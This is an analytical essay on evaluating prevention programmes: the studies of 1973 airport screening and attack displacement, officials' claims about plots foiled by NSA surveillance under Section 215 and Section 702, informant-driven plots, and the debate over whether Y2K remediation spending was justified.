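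Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, returned to the question with a worldwide list of attempts. For each attempt before 1986, they analyzed how long it took for the next one to follow. After early 1973, the rate of new attempts on flights from US airports was about 80 percent lower than their model would otherwise imply. The effect disappeared when they replaced the actual starting date with later ones, which is some evidence that they had not just found a gradual decline. But several measures from January and February 1973 came too close together to separate, so the analysis had to treat them as one. An interrupted time series can link a drop to a date, but it can't show which of the changes on that date caused it.

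### Displacement

*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) reports that the metal detectors introduced in airports in 1973 reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages. An evaluation that counted only hijackings would have missed these increases and judged airport screening a clear success. Enders and Sandler used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 on attacks by transnational terrorists and modeled several kinds of attack together. Each kind of attack had its own equation, which included the policy and the recent numbers of all the other kinds, so they could see whether kidnappings tended to rise when hijackings fell.

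Enders explains the reasoning in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. Terrorist groups have limited resources, as businesses do, so when one type of attack requires more resources, they switch to similar types. Economists often model this as a game in which the government chooses its defenses first and terrorists then choose their attacks, as *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes. Attackers may also move to countries that can't afford the same protection, so a study that counts attacks only in the protected country can miss the displacement.

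Displacement matters when judging a program because the new attacks may be worse than the ones it prevented. Suppose that screening prevents ten hijackings that would have killed one person each, but terrorists instead carry out four assassinations or kidnappings that kill three people each. Attacks fall by six, but deaths rise from ten to twelve. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler drew a similar conclusion about embassies. When attackers targeted people instead of protected facilities, there may have been fewer recorded incidents but more harm to people.

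Lum and colleagues concluded that the good and bad effects of airport screening cancel out, since the average across all the findings on it was close to zero. This conclusion is too strong, because an average of findings doesn't measure the total change in attacks. If hijackings fall by six and each of three other kinds of attack rises by seven, attacks rise by fifteen in total, but the average change per kind is less than four. The findings also overlap, because a bombing that kills someone can count both as a bombing and as an event with deaths.

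Most of the people who gave up hijacking were not terrorists. In the main analysis by Dugan and colleagues, 123 of 826 hijacking attempts had a terrorist motive. Many of the others involved people who wanted a flight to Cuba or a ransom. Someone who wanted to reach Cuba had little reason to assassinate a diplomat instead when metal detectors made hijacking harder. For these hijackers, screening was probably a gain with little displacement to other attacks.

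The evidence that screening prevented hijackings is weaker for terrorist hijackings than for others. Dugan and colleagues report that the 1973 measures significantly reduced other hijackings but not terrorist ones. They estimate that the rate of attempts fell by 47 percent for terrorists and 63 percent for everyone else. With so few terrorist cases, the data are compatible with anything from a 76 percent reduction to a 17 percent increase in terrorist attempts. The study therefore does not show that screening had no effect on terrorists, and the difference between the two groups was well within what chance could produce.

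The increase in other attacks is also less certain than the drop in hijackings. Landes could compare American hijackings with foreign ones, but it is hard to find terrorists unaffected by airport screening whose kidnappings could show what would have happened without it. Some of the increase may have come from new groups or new conflicts in the 1970s. Evaluators can still learn from these studies to count likely substitutes along with the attack a program targets.

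### The count since 2006

A later evidence map covers studies from 2002 to 2021 of programs that involve police, courts or prisons and aim to prevent radicalization, violent extremism or terrorism. Evidence maps list the existing research on a topic without pooling the results. This one includes 68 evaluations and two systematic reviews, selected from almost 77,000 records.

The map found 68 studies and the other search found seven, but the two searches had different rules. The map left out work by intelligence agencies, soldiers and legislators unless police, courts or prisons took part, and it included studies of any outcome. Only 14 of its studies measured the number of terrorist incidents, four measured deaths, and one looked at displacement. Others measured how well investigators detected guilt or how well agencies shared information.

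Sixteen of the studies were randomized experiments, a design that Lum and colleagues had thought impractical to require. Seven of the experiments tested methods of investigation. Only two measured an outcome in the map's terrorism category, which includes attacks and citizens' willingness to report terrorism.

### Programs against violent extremism

Some programs try to reach people before they become terrorists, or to persuade convicted extremists to give up violence. Among the map's 70 entries, only four dealt purely with radicalization and 12 with both radicalization and terrorism. Five measured extremism or radicalization in any form. None measured whether convicted extremists reoffended, and none evaluated an online program. The two systematic reviews, one on police efforts to build ties with communities and one on police working with other agencies, each found very few studies that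 met its standards.

Several prison services have special units or rehabilitation courses for extremists, but these are hard to study because each deals with few people and researchers struggle to get access to sensitive data about them.

A program's effect is hard to measure even with a larger number of participants, as in Britain's Prevent program, which takes referrals of people thought to be at risk of being drawn into terrorism. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the people referred would carry out an attack without the program. In a group of 5,000, Prevent could stop five attacks at most, and the other 4,995 people would never have attacked anyway. An evaluator who counted everyone who didn't become a terrorist as a success would find a success rate of 99.9 percent even if the program had no effect.

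Failures, by contrast, are easy to see. In July 2024 a teenager with three earlier referrals to Prevent murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, in northwest England. The case is good evidence about how officials handled those referrals, but not about how many other people the program turned away from violence.

A fair test of Prevent would compare the people it helped with similar people who received no help, but few officials would agree to withhold help from those who seem most dangerous. A comparison would be more feasible among people at lower risk, or among communities. One American program, run by Muslim scholars and community leaders with the police and other agencies, held town hall meetings and built a network for referring people at high risk. The US Department of Homeland Security has given local organizations grants for this kind of prevention work. When a grant program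 has more good applicants than it can fund, it could choose among them by lottery and follow both the applicants it funded and those it did not. Researchers would have to measure something more common than attacks, such as support for violence or willingness to seek help for a friend. They would then need separate evidence that changes in these attitudes lead to fewer attacks.

### Why there are so few evaluations

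Lum and colleagues attribute much of the scarcity of outcome studies to the nature of terrorism and the habits of the agencies that fight it. We can use the metal detector studies to check which of these obstacles researchers can overcome.

Rarity is the hardest of these problems. Researchers could study hijacking because there were 124 American cases in five years. No hijackings originated in the United States between 1991 and 1999, so an identical study of a new measure in that decade would have had no cases to count. Landes points out that if deterrence ended hijacking completely, a method based on the time between hijackings would also have nothing to analyze after the policy began. He therefore also counted hijackings per quarter, because a quarter with none is still a data point. But this only helps when the earlier quarters contain enough events, and attacks on the scale of September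 11 are inherently rare.

Secrecy was less of an obstacle than one might expect. The studies in the review used aviation records and published chronologies of attacks. To estimate the effect of universal searches, Landes needed the date they began, but he didn't need all of the profile that airlines and the government used to pick out likely hijackers and tried to keep secret. Secrecy is a more serious obstacle for covert work, such as infiltrating a group, where outsiders may not know when a program started or whom it targeted. Some secrecy is also habit. Lum and colleagues note that police forces once thought they couldn't safely give crime data to researchers, but many later did so and benefited.

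The lack of a comparison group is partly unavoidable, but governments often create the problem by introducing a measure everywhere at once. When a rule applies to every airport on the same day, no airport remains as a control. Landes used earlier years and foreign hijackings as substitutes, with the weaknesses described above. If governments had started screening at a random half of airports, they could have measured its effect directly, although hijackers might have moved to the other half. Officials may have been reluctant to accept a few months of unequal protection during a wave of hijackings.

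A government can remove two obstacles to evaluation, lack of money and lack of demand. US spending on homeland security outside the Defense Department rose from $9 billion in 2000 to $32 billion in 2005, yet Lum and colleagues found no sign that any of the small share spent on research went to evaluating programs. In 2004, a House subcommittee had auditors check whether national strategies stated goals and assigned responsibilities, but not whether they reduced attacks. The National Science Foundation, which does not run airport security, helped pay for Landes's study and for work by Enders and Sandler. Such outside funding may be necessary, because an agency that pays for an evaluation of its own program risks learning that the program doesn't work.

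### What a missing evaluation means

A defender of an unevaluated program can correctly reply that nobody has shown it to be ineffective. Lum and colleagues make the same point about harsher punishments for hijackers. Their later article, *Is counter-terrorism policy evidence-based?*, concludes that it is not. That is a criticism of how governments choose programs, and a program chosen without good evidence may still be effective.

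The programs in the seven studies are also unrepresentative, because researchers picked policies that had a clear starting date and targeted a harm frequent enough to count. We therefore can't assume that border checks or bomb-sniffing dogs work as poorly as the average program studied, or as well as metal detectors. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programs, lists airport screening as "Promising" for reducing hijackings, with the caveat that the underlying studies include none of the measures introduced since 2001.

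But the defender's reply doesn't support the program either. The increase in attacks after the raid on Libya shows that a counterterrorism measure can make matters worse, at least for a time, so an unevaluated program may be useless or even harmful. How an evaluator should interpret the lack of published results depends on the reason for it. If nobody has studied the program, that shouldn't change the evaluator's beliefs about it. If an agency has studied it and would have been eager to announce good results, the lack of published results is some evidence that they were bad.

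The metal detector studies are the closest thing to an outcome study of the shoe rule, but the comparison is weak. Dugan and colleagues suggest that metal detectors may have deterred hijackers because everyone could see them, while the less visible screening rules of 1972 had little effect on American flights. Taking off one's shoes at a checkpoint was just as visible. But there were many hijackers to deter in 1972, and nobody has shown that there were many shoe bombers to deter.

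## Checking claims of foiled plots

Few counterterrorism programs have outcome studies, so officials usually defend a program by naming plots they say it foiled. An evaluator can check each claim against the arrests, the court files and the date investigators first heard of the case.

### Five questions

1. Was there a plot? Sending money to a terrorist group is a crime, but it isn't a plan for an attack.
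2. Could it have succeeded? This depends on whether the plotters had, or could have obtained, the weapons, skills and access they needed.
3. What did the program contribute? It may have supplied the first lead, added a detail to an open case, or only confirmed what investigators already knew.
4. Would other means have found the plot in time? A relative's tip or an ordinary court order might have led to the same people.
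5. Would the plotters have failed or got caught anyway? Richard Reid got his shoe bomb past the checkpoint but could not light it before passengers and crew overpowered him.

Suppose an agency lists 50 successes for a program. Forty were actual plots, and 20 of those could have succeeded. The program supplied an essential lead in 10 of the 20, but other means would have found seven of these in time. Of the remaining three, one would have collapsed by itself, so the program prevented two attacks.

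Evaluators can usually only estimate the probability that a plot would have succeeded or that another method would have detected it. If a plot had a 50 percent chance of succeeding without interference and a 30 percent chance of escaping every other method of detection, the program that found it prevented 0.15 attacks on average. That can still be a large benefit. If the attack would have killed 100 people, the program saved 15 lives on average.

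### The claim of 54 plots

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). The documents revealed details of two programs. Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, including the numbers, time and length of each call but not its content. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), it collected the content of emails and calls of foreigners abroad.

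Less than two weeks after the first story, the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told a House committee that the programs had helped prevent "over 50 potential terrorist events". ProPublica's *Claim on “Attacks Thwarted” by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* (2013) traces how the figure was used after that. According to a chart that the NSA declassified in July, the programs had contributed to the government's understanding of terrorism on 54 occasions and, "in many cases", enabled it to disrupt potential attacks.

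Officials and legislators soon dropped the qualifications. A slide at one of Alexander's own talks that month read "54 ATTACKS THWARTED". Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, told the House that the programs had stopped 54 attacks in the United States and Europe. Representative Joe Heck credited all 54 to Section 215 alone and called them all plots against the United States. The House narrowly defeated the amendment he was arguing against, which would have stopped the bulk collection of phone records.

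In the talk with the slide, Alexander divided the 54 cases into 42 plots and 12 cases of people giving terrorists material support, such as money. At a Senate hearing that autumn, Senator Patrick Leahy asked him to confirm that the cases were not all plots and that only 13 had some connection to the United States, and Alexander answered "Yes". Leahy, who had read the full classified list, thought the surveillance had some value but said that the plots "weren't all thwarted".

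That left at most 42 plots, most of them abroad. The public had no figures for how many could have succeeded or how many the government would have discovered anyway. The total also combined cases from two very different programs. Alexander said Section 702 had provided the first tip in about half of the cases, so the total was not evidence that the government also needed the phone records.

### The four public cases

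The NSA publicly identified four of the 54 cases. An agency under criticism would presumably choose strong examples, though it might have to withhold some that would reveal a method it still uses.

| Case | Was there a plot? | Could it have succeeded? | NSA contribution | Other means in time? | Failure anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zazi, New York subway | Yes | Perhaps | First lead, from emails | Disputed | Unknown |
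| Headley, Danish newspaper | Yes | Unknown | Disputed | Yes, a British tip | Unknown |
| Ouazzani, New York Stock Exchange | Only an early idea | Very unlikely | First lead, from emails | Unknown | Yes, the plotters had dropped it |
| Moalin, money for al-Shabaab | No | No attack planned | Lead from phone records | Probably | No attack planned |

The strongest case is Najibullah Zazi's plot to bomb the New York subway. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, describes it in its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014). In September 2009, the NSA was monitoring the email address of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to ask urgently about the right mixture for explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Zazi and followed him from Colorado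 to New York, where he and his associates planned to attack within the week. PCLOB thinks the attack might have succeeded without the NSA's tip, although Zazi's question suggests that he was still having trouble with the bomb.

The Associated Press found that the FBI could already monitor email accounts linked to terrorists before Congress passed the surveillance laws of 2007 and 2008. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board accepts that the older procedure might have been enough in some cases. But that procedure required a court order for each target, which often took weeks to get, so the government would have watched fewer people and might have missed important messages.

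In the stock exchange case, surveillance of an extremist in Yemen led the FBI to Khalid Ouazzani in Kansas City, and through him to al-Qaeda associates who had once considered bombing the exchange. One of them had written a short report using the kind of information found on Google Earth and in tourist brochures. His contact in Yemen tore it up and threw it in the street. The men pleaded guilty to supporting al-Qaeda, but prosecutors charged nobody with planning an attack.

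Officials also credited the NSA with helping to stop an attack on a Danish newspaper by David Coleman Headley, an American who had helped plan the 2008 Mumbai attacks. ProPublica investigated and concluded that a tip from British intelligence had led the authorities to Headley.

Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego cabdriver, sent $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab, but nobody accused him of planning an attack. His is the only case in which the NSA said its surveillance had played the main part, and the only one of the four that depended on the bulk phone records.

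### Bulk phone records

NSA analysts started each search of the phone records with a number they had reason to link to a terrorist group. The search listed every number in contact with it over the previous five years, and usually every number in contact with those. If each number has 100 contacts, the two steps produce 10,000 numbers. In 2012, the agency searched for 288 numbers or other identifiers and sent the FBI 12 tips for further investigation.

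These figures come from the President's Review Group, five experts whom President Obama asked to examine the surveillance programs. They reported in December 2013 that the phone records had been "not essential to preventing attacks" and that investigators could readily have obtained the same information in time with ordinary orders for particular people's records. The court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance had approved the program after the NSA called it the only effective way to continuously track certain terrorist groups.

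PCLOB reached a similar conclusion in January 2014, after classified briefings. According to ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*, the board found no case of a threat to the country in which the phone records had changed an investigation's outcome. It also knew of no case in which the program had directly helped discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. Three of the five members supported the report. One of the two dissenters, Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed with its analysis of the program's effectiveness, Rappler reported.

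The think tank New America used public records rather than the NSA's list. Its paper *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* examined what started the investigations of 225 people charged in the United States with terrorism offenses after September 11, all recruited by al-Qaeda or a similar group or inspired by its ideology. Traditional methods such as informants, community tips and targeted intelligence work accounted for most cases. Bulk phone records helped start at most 1.8 percent, or about four people's cases. Section 702 surveillance played a role in 4.4 percent, and NSA surveillance under an unidentified authority in 1.3 percent.

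For 62 people, or 28 percent, public records did not show what had started the investigation. If NSA surveillance had started all of these investigations, its share would rise to about 35 percent. The sample also leaves out plots abroad and cases that ended without American charges. It is therefore a better test of the phone records, which the NSA kept mainly to find terrorists inside the United States, than of Section 702.

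New America's account of the Moalin case weakens the argument that the NSA's bulk phone records saved valuable time. After the database linked a Somali number to Moalin, the FBI waited two months before wiretapping his phone. Senator Ron Wyden argued that the NSA could have obtained the relevant records with a court order.

### Surveillance under Section 702

The same board found much more value in Section 702. Its 2014 report separates cases that began with the surveillance from those in which it assisted.

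| What PCLOB counted | Approximate number of cases |
|---|---|
| Section 702 data first identified unknown terrorists or plots | 30 |
| The data supported an existing investigation | 20 |
| The case had some connection to the United States | 15 |
| The people and plots were entirely abroad | 40 |

The board counted well over 100 arrests in these cases, and most of the cases came from the list of 54. It attributes the program's success partly to the fact that the NSA chooses particular foreigners whom it expects to communicate useful intelligence, rather than collecting everyone's records. The NSA chose 89,138 such people in 2013.

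The 30 cases are good evidence of what the program contributed but weaker evidence of how many attacks it prevented, because PCLOB did not publish an estimate of how many plots would have succeeded or how many the older procedure would have caught. Counting only the cases that began with Section 702 could overstate its effect, because another lead might have arrived soon after, or understate it, because a detail added to an existing investigation may be what allows the police to find a bomb.

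In a 2023 report, the board again judged the program valuable. But its majority found little support for the value of the FBI's nearly five million searches for Americans in the collected data from 2019 to 2022, and recommended that a court approve access to the results. Plots that Section 702 uncovered by watching foreigners don't show that these searches were useful, so an evaluator has to examine what the searches themselves added.

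In June 2026 the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up a House bill to renew Section 702, and the surveillance authority expired on June 12. Collection continues because a court had already approved it for a year, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the court's orders run until March 17, 2027, and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. Evaluators therefore cannot use a quiet period since June to judge whether the country can do without the program.

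### A British audit with a different result

David Anderson, a barrister and then the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, led the Bulk Powers Review of 2016 while Parliament was considering new surveillance legislation. His team examined about 60 case studies from the intelligence agencies, questioned staff, and asked whether other means could have achieved the same results. They concluded that alternatives existed in some cases but were often slower, less effective, more dangerous or more intrusive. They considered the operational case proven for three kinds of bulk surveillance, including the collection of phone records. They thought there was also a case for a fourth kind, large-scale hacking of devices, but that the agencies had not yet proved it.

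One reason for the different verdict on phone records may be that British agencies used theirs more. MI5, the domestic security service, made 20,042 applications to consult its bulk records in 2015, compared with the NSA's 288 identifiers in 2012. The units differ, but the gap is large. MI5 also kept the records for only 12 months, so the value it found did not depend on a five-year archive.

The American and British reviewers also applied different standards. The Americans asked whether the phone records had been essential or had changed the outcome, while Anderson's team counted it in a power's favor if the alternatives were worse. A program that saves investigators two days can meet the British standard but not the American one. Whether those two days matter depends on how close the plotters are to attacking.

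Anderson's conclusion also doesn't settle whether the benefits justified the intrusion into privacy, which the government had not asked him to decide. And because the case studies came from the agencies, they are better evidence that bulk powers can work than of how often the powers do work. A random sample of all searches would have given some idea of the failures too.

### What defenders of surveillance reply

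Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, served on the President's Review Group but objected to the way commentators used its findings. In an op-ed reprinted in Hot Air's *Correcting the record on NSA review* (2013), he argued that a program can be important without having been essential to preventing attacks so far. He wrote that the phone records helped rule out leads. When the CIA was following terrorist activity overseas in the summer of 2013, the records gave some confidence that the activity had no connection to the United States.

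Investigators who can rule out an American connection can send their people elsewhere. A count of foiled plots omits this benefit, whose size depends on how complete the records are. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a foreign suspect has an accomplice in the United States. If the database would show 90 percent of such contacts, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 2 percent. If it would show only 30 percent, the chance is still 15 percent. The Review Group warned against relying on negative results because the NSA had only part of the records of a few phone companies.

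PCLOB raised a different objection. It accepted that such reassurance could save time in an emergency, but questioned whether helping in cases where there is no threat to the country was a good enough reason for the public to accept the routine collection of all its phone records.

Defenders also say that surveillance speeds up investigations. The two-month delay in Moalin's case is evidence against this for phone records, although the records may have saved time in other cases. The argument is stronger for Section 702, because the older FISA process often took weeks. In an emergency, the attorney general could approve surveillance immediately and apply to the court within seven days, but only if officials already had enough evidence about the target. They might not have had that evidence for an unknown person's email contact.

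Morell's broadest argument was that the phone records program "needs to be successful only once to be invaluable". A few years without a success don't prove a program useless. If the program would foil one major attack every ten years on average, it would still have about a 50 percent chance of foiling none in the seven years before the reviews. But the same argument could be made for any program against a rare disaster, including one that will never foil anything. Anyone making it also has to give a reason to expect a success and calculate how many attacks the program must avert to justify its spending.

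Morell's reason was that the program would probably have prevented the September 11 attacks. PCLOB rejected that claim (Techdirt, *Federal Civil Liberties Board To Issue Scathing Condemnation Of Bulk Metadata Program*). New America's researchers point out that the government already knew before the attacks that two of the hijackers were in the United States. They argue that the problem was agencies' failure to understand and share the information they had, which more phone records would not have solved.

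Fear of surveillance may keep some people from plotting attacks at all. An audit of foiled plots can't count these cases, so it may understate what a program achieves. However, deterrence is a poor defense of the phone records program before June 2013, because people did not know it existed. They might have feared surveillance in general, but then the evaluator must ask how much this program added to that fear. Once terrorists know about a program, they may also switch to couriers or encrypted messages. This displacement can slow them down but also make them harder to find.

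Publishing a success may reveal to terrorists how investigators found them. But someone outside the agency can check the evidence without making it public. Leahy read the classified list, and both PCLOB and Anderson's team examined secret material. Classified evidence can also weaken an official claim. In 2020, the federal appeals court that reviewed Moalin's conviction wrote that if officials' public statements had suggested that the phone records contributed to the evidence at his trial, the classified record did not support that impression.

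This arrangement works only if the outsiders can reach unwelcome conclusions without losing their jobs. President Trump fired two Democratic members of PCLOB, and *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) says he did so without cause. In November 2026, their lawyer argued before a federal appeals court that Congress had meant the board to be independent of the president (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). If presidents can remove members at will, readers will have less reason to trust a favorable report based on evidence they cannot see.

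### Plots developed with informants

Informants make it harder to judge whether a plot could have succeeded and whether it would have failed without intervention. Some informants only report what they hear. Others, working with the police, suggest a target, offer money or supply a fake bomb. In New America's study, investigators used an informant in 23 of the 62 cases whose origin was unknown, but the researchers could not tell whether the informant had started the investigation or joined it later.

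In 2009, the FBI arrested four men from Newburgh, New York, after they planted what they believed were bombs outside synagogues in the Bronx. An FBI informant had supplied the fake bombs and offered one of the men $250,000. The plot as it stood was harmless, so to decide what the operation prevented, an evaluator has to judge whether, without the informant, the men would have found real explosives, a plan and the money to carry it out.

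A conviction doesn't establish that a plot would have gone ahead without the government's involvement. Under American entrapment law, a jury considers whether the government induced the crime and whether the defendant was already disposed to commit it. A defendant may be willing to bomb a synagogue without knowing how to make a bomb. The Newburgh jury rejected the entrapment defense, yet the judge said at sentencing that only the government could have made a terrorist out of the group's leader.

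Investigators reply that a willing recruit might have met a real bomb-maker if an informant hadn't found him first, and that the police can't responsibly wait to find out. This may justify an operation even when the suspect seems incompetent, but not counting every such case as one prevented attack. If one in twenty of these suspects would otherwise have carried out an attack, twenty convictions prevent one attack on average.

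Nobody knows what proportion of suspects would have become dangerous without an informant's help, but case files can narrow the range. An evaluator can check whether the suspect had looked for weapons or contacted a terrorist group before meeting the informant, who first proposed the target, and who paid for the equipment. A man who had already bought bomb ingredients was much more likely to become dangerous without help than one who needed an informant to drive him to the target. Evaluators should count cases in which the informant supplied most of the plan separately, and leave them out when estimating how often terrorists would attack without the program. Otherwise, each new undercover operation will make the threat look larger and the program more successful.

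## Comparing those who prepared with those who did not: the Y2K dispute

Evaluators check foiled plots one at a time, but for Y2K they can compare organizations that prepared with those that did not. In *The Millennium Bug*, a study finished three weeks before January 1, 2000, Ross Anderson (1999) describes how British companies such as BT and Unilever spent nine-figure sums on repairs while their counterparts in Korea and the Czech Republic did nothing. He reasoned that the two groups could not both be right, because they used similar equipment.

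No country had a major disruption in January 2000, even though some companies had done nothing to prepare. This supports their decision only if they gained nothing from other people's repairs, had as much to lose as the companies that prepared, and reported their failures as fully.

### The fault and its repair

For decades programmers saved storage space by keeping only the last two digits of a year. A program that calculates the age of someone born in 1960 gets 99 − 60 = 39 in 1999, but 00 − 60 = −60 in 2000. It may then print nonsense, reject the record or stop. A payment card that expires in 00 appears to have expired in 1900, and a list sorted by date puts January 2000 before December 1999. At Berlin's German Opera, the payroll software treated a child born in 1995 as a 95-year-old and denied the parents a family subsidy.

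Martyn Thomas, who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K services, describes the repair work in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). A company began by listing its equipment and programs, which was often hard because many companies no longer had the current version of their own code. Programmers then searched the code for dates, or set a machine's clock forward to see what happened at midnight.

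The most lasting repair was to rewrite every year with four digits, but this also meant changing the stored data and every connected system. With a cheaper method, called windowing, programs read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999, which works only for dates through 2019. Many companies bought new systems instead, and others set their clocks back a number of years. Most fixes outside the United States were of this last kind, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, which oversaw American preparations.

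### What it cost

Estimates of the cost differ widely, and nobody agreed on how to count it. Most of the estimates below come from the Senate committee's report. The figure for private organizations comes from the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which governments set up under United Nations auspices to share information about repairs. International Data Corporation (IDC) and Gartner are market research firms, and Gartner also sold advice on Y2K.

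| Who spent the money | Estimate | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | $8.34 billion | Office of Management and Budget |
| United States, public and private | $100 billion | Commerce Department |
| United States, public and private | $134 billion | IDC |
| United States, public and private | $150–225 billion | Gartner |
| Private organizations worldwide | $200 billion | International Y2K Cooperation Center |
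| Whole world | $320 billion | IDC |
| Whole world | $500 billion | A *Newsweek* journalist |

All of these figures somewhat overstate the net cost. The Commerce Department noted that some Y2K spending only brought forward equipment purchases that companies would have made anyway.

### Quiggin's case against the spending

In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2004) argues that most of the money was wasted. He had already written skeptical newspaper columns in 1998 and 1999, so he was not relying on hindsight alone. He thought the right policy for all but a few critical systems was *fix on failure*, or repairing a system only when it breaks.

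His main evidence is that none of the unprepared suffered the failures that experts had predicted. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians confined their repairs to critical systems. Taskforce 2000, a British business group, advised travelers to stay away from Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Eastern European governments with more pressing worries almost entirely ignored the problem. Millions of small firms also did little or nothing to prepare.

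Quiggin also doubted the theory behind the predictions. Software has always had errors, and when a failure would be intolerable, engineers build in backups or make the system stop in a safe state. Programmers had also been getting leap years wrong since the 1960s without anyone outside the computer room noticing. The most frightening predictions concerned *embedded systems*, the chips inside elevators, pumps and other equipment. Quiggin pointed out that a chip loses the date whenever someone changes its battery, so a device that depended on the right date would already have failed.

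The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the American effort, had expected trouble among small firms. When little was seen, it said that companies could fix most Y2K problems before the public noticed. Surveys had found that over 70 percent of companies had Y2K glitches before January 2000. Quiggin replies that the Council was describing a successful policy of "fix on failure".

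Quiggin also complains that nobody evaluated the spending afterwards. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion and published a 17-page report with no comparison of costs and benefits. Quiggin suspects that this estimate is too high, because the federal government's own program cost only about half a billion. The American Council's report ran to about 30 pages and mostly summarized its own activities. Nearly ten years later, Slate reported that no government, private or academic body had looked into the matter since. Quiggin attributes both the spending and the lack of evaluation mainly to a desire to avoid blame.

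### What a quiet 1999 could show

Quiggin thinks officials had enough evidence to change course by the middle of 1999. Many programs process future dates, and many organizations began their fiscal year 2000 during 1999, so some failures should have come early. Gartner expected 35 percent of the failures in 1999, 10 percent on January 1, 2000, and 55 percent during the rest of 2000. Pew Charitable Trusts' *First Y2K Doomsday Passes With Whimper Instead of Bang* (1999) reported that American states that started fiscal year 2000 in July 1999 had so little trouble that skeptics said it should calm most fears. By Gartner's figures, about twice as many failures were still to come as had already happened. Since no critical system had failed, Quiggin concluded that the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero.

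With no critical failures in 1999, the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper limit of 3 on the expected number for that year. If 1999 contained 35 percent of the expected total, the limit on the total is 3/0.35, or about 8.6, which leaves about 5.6 after 1999. The absence of failures in 1999 is strong evidence against a general collapse, because someone who predicted 1,000 critical failures should have expected 350 of them that year. But it couldn't rule out five later failures, which could do great harm if they included a large bank or a power grid.

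The limit also depends on whether critical systems would fail on the same schedule as others. Accounting programs process future dates, but a factory controller usually needs only the current date, so it would not be expected to fail before midnight on December 31. Gartner's own chart, which the Senate committee reprinted, put a spike in embedded-system failures at that moment. If only 10 percent of critical failures were due in 1999, a quiet year would be compatible with a total of 30 critical failures, 27 of them still to come.

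The systems that people watched in 1999 had also been partly repaired. Programmers had good reason to start with the programs that would fail soonest. If by 1999 they had already removed 80 percent of the critical faults due to appear that year, the quiet year would be compatible with about 43 critical failures in a world without repairs, 28 of them from January 2000 onwards. Quiggin could answer that he was proposing to stop further work, not to undo finished repairs. However, most of the unfinished work was on systems that the events of 1999 had not yet tested.

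### The Senate committee's answer

The committee judged that the effort was justified and the spending necessary. Testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999 had convinced it that the threat was real and the consequences of inaction were too dire to do less. This reasoning supports the decision given what people knew at the time, but it doesn't show how many failures the spending prevented.

In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001 percent, or 10 failures per million chips instead of at least 20,000. Some of the difference may come from how people defined failure. The International Y2K Cooperation Center observed that for embedded processors the word often meant that a manager would get incorrect information, not that a service would stop. The low figure supports Quiggin's view of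 embedded systems, but it came after most of the money had been spent.

The quiet at home did not surprise the committee. The quiet abroad did, and it offered four explanations:

1. Americans knew little about how prepared other countries were or how far their power and phone networks depended on computers.
2. Countries that started late did more repair work in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realized.
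3. Multinational companies fixed their foreign operations and pushed their host countries to prepare.
4. Countries that had left it too late for repairs ran equipment by hand or kept extra staff on duty, so that they could deal with failures quickly.

The second and third explanations would mean that the "unprepared" countries had prepared after all. The fourth supports Quiggin's argument, because a country that puts technicians on standby and waits for things to break is following a policy of fix on failure. The committee said these plans worked better than expected.

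### What spoils the comparison

Repairs by one organization often protected others. Suppose 100 firms use the same accounting software, and one of them pays $1 million to find a fault in it. The supplier then sends everyone a free patch. None of the 100 firms has a failure in January 2000, so comparing the firm that paid with the 99 that did not shows no benefit, even though all 100 would have had failures without the patch. When a prevention program also protects people outside it, comparing them with those inside it understates the program's effect.

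Y2K repairs were cheaper for those who started late. In 1996, experts put the cost at $1 to $2 per line of code and expected it to pass $4 by 1998. Instead, it fell to a few cents because programmers wrote tools that found the faults automatically. A program of 500,000 lines would cost $500,000 to repair at $1 a line, but $15,000 at three cents. The International Y2K Cooperation Center adds that late starters also knew where to look, since others had already tested power plants, phone systems and elevators and found serious risks in only a few places.

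Quiggin has two replies. First, if the danger lay in vast numbers of devices that each needed checking, other people's work could not have helped much. Second, if a country could safely wait for others to do the work, Australia should have waited too. The first reply is sound for a company's own custom code and for firms that never installed anything, but not for a patch to a widely used product. The second is good advice for a single country, but not every country can wait, because somebody has to write the patches.

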